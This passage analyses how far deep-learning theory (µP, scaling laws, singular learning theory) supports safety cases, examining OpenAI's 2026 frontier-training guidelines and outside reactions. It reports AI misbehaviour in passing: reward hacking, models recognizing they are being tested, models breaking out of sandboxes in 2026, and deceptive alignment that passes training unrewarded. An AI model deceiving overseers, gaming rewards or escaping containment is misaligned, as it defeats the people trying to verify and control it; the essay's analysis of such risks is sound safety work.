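Critics on AI-safety forums doubt that µP, the most successful application of infinite-width theory, matters much for safety, because its scaling rules don't show what a network has learned. A defender of the theory there agreed that µP on its own isn't relevant to safety, but valued it as evidence that deep-learning theory can produce practical results. The critics seem right that µP doesn't show what goals a network has learned. It might still help indirectly by making small and large models train more similarly, so that safety experiments on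 small models are more informative about large ones. But the evidence for transfer between model sizes is about learning rates and losses, and no one has tested whether goals or habits transfer too.

Perplexity, an aggregate quantity, may soon have a role in regulation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed capability limits based on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a limit. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so scaling laws could predict before a run starts whether the model will cross such a limit.

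The measurements would have to be precise, because under the refitted law, giving Chinchilla 49 times as much compute would lower its perplexity only from about 7.2 to 6.7. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable through reinforcement learning without coming any closer to the limit.

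### Applying the four questions

| | Predicting goals | Debate guarantees | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quantities grow? | No: the argument needs training situations that expose every wrong goal | Only if training reaches an equilibrium, which nobody can yet confirm | Partly: singular learning theory lets data grow while the network stays fixed |
| Holds for the whole run? | Unclear: one version describes only the end point, the other an assumed route | No: the guarantee begins at convergence | Yes for the measurements, but not for the theory that interprets them |
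| Covers the behaviour? | Yes, directly | Honesty, apart from a share $\varepsilon$ of cases | Only if the measured quantity is known to track the behaviour |
| Includes the real training method? | No: it replaces the optimizer with general biases | No: it assumes players that find the best strategies | Yes for the measurements, though singular learning theory describes Bayesian sampling |

The results most relevant to dangerous behaviour are the furthest from real training. Monitoring does best on these questions overall, because it can use measurements from the run itself, but nobody has yet connected those measurements to a model's goals. A prediction that fails one of the questions may still be true, but a safety case would need other evidence on that point.

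### What OpenAI asks for

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If new behaviour appears at every level, a limit extrapolated from smaller models is weak evidence about models at the next level.

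OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the technical measures include removing opportunities for reward hacking, hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders, using checkpoints from the run to test the training environment's security, and monitoring the agents live. Under the management rules described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior executives review the safety case, and each can veto the run. Training should pause automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

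None of these measures depends on a theorem about infinite networks, a proof of convergence or a scaling law. The closest is a recommendation to track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and to block further progress when that rate crosses set thresholds. The rate is an aggregate quantity, but no theory predicts how it will change or what level is dangerous.

OpenAI's practice includes an informal extrapolation from smaller training runs to a larger one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while smaller-scale training provided more evidence of alignment. That evidence helps only to the extent that behaviour carries over to the larger run, which is uncertain, since at least one remedy for reward hacking worked on small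 models but backfired on a larger one. Runs at several sizes would make the extrapolation easier to check than a single small run would.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already in use, and said that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and other security measures. That seems sensible given the state of the theory, because a sandbox that contains a model is useful whatever goal the model has. But models broke out of earlier sandboxes in 2026, so containment needs evidence too.

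Outside reactions have been cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a great improvement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to audit safety cases before anyone has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to pass.

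Independent assessors have begun work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine: that training did not incentivize subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about incentives is closest to learning theory, and access to checkpoints and training data should help Apollo test it. But this claim could be true even of a deceptively aligned model, because in Hubinger's argument the deceptive model and the aligned one earn the same reward, so training can produce the deceptive one without ever rewarding subversion.
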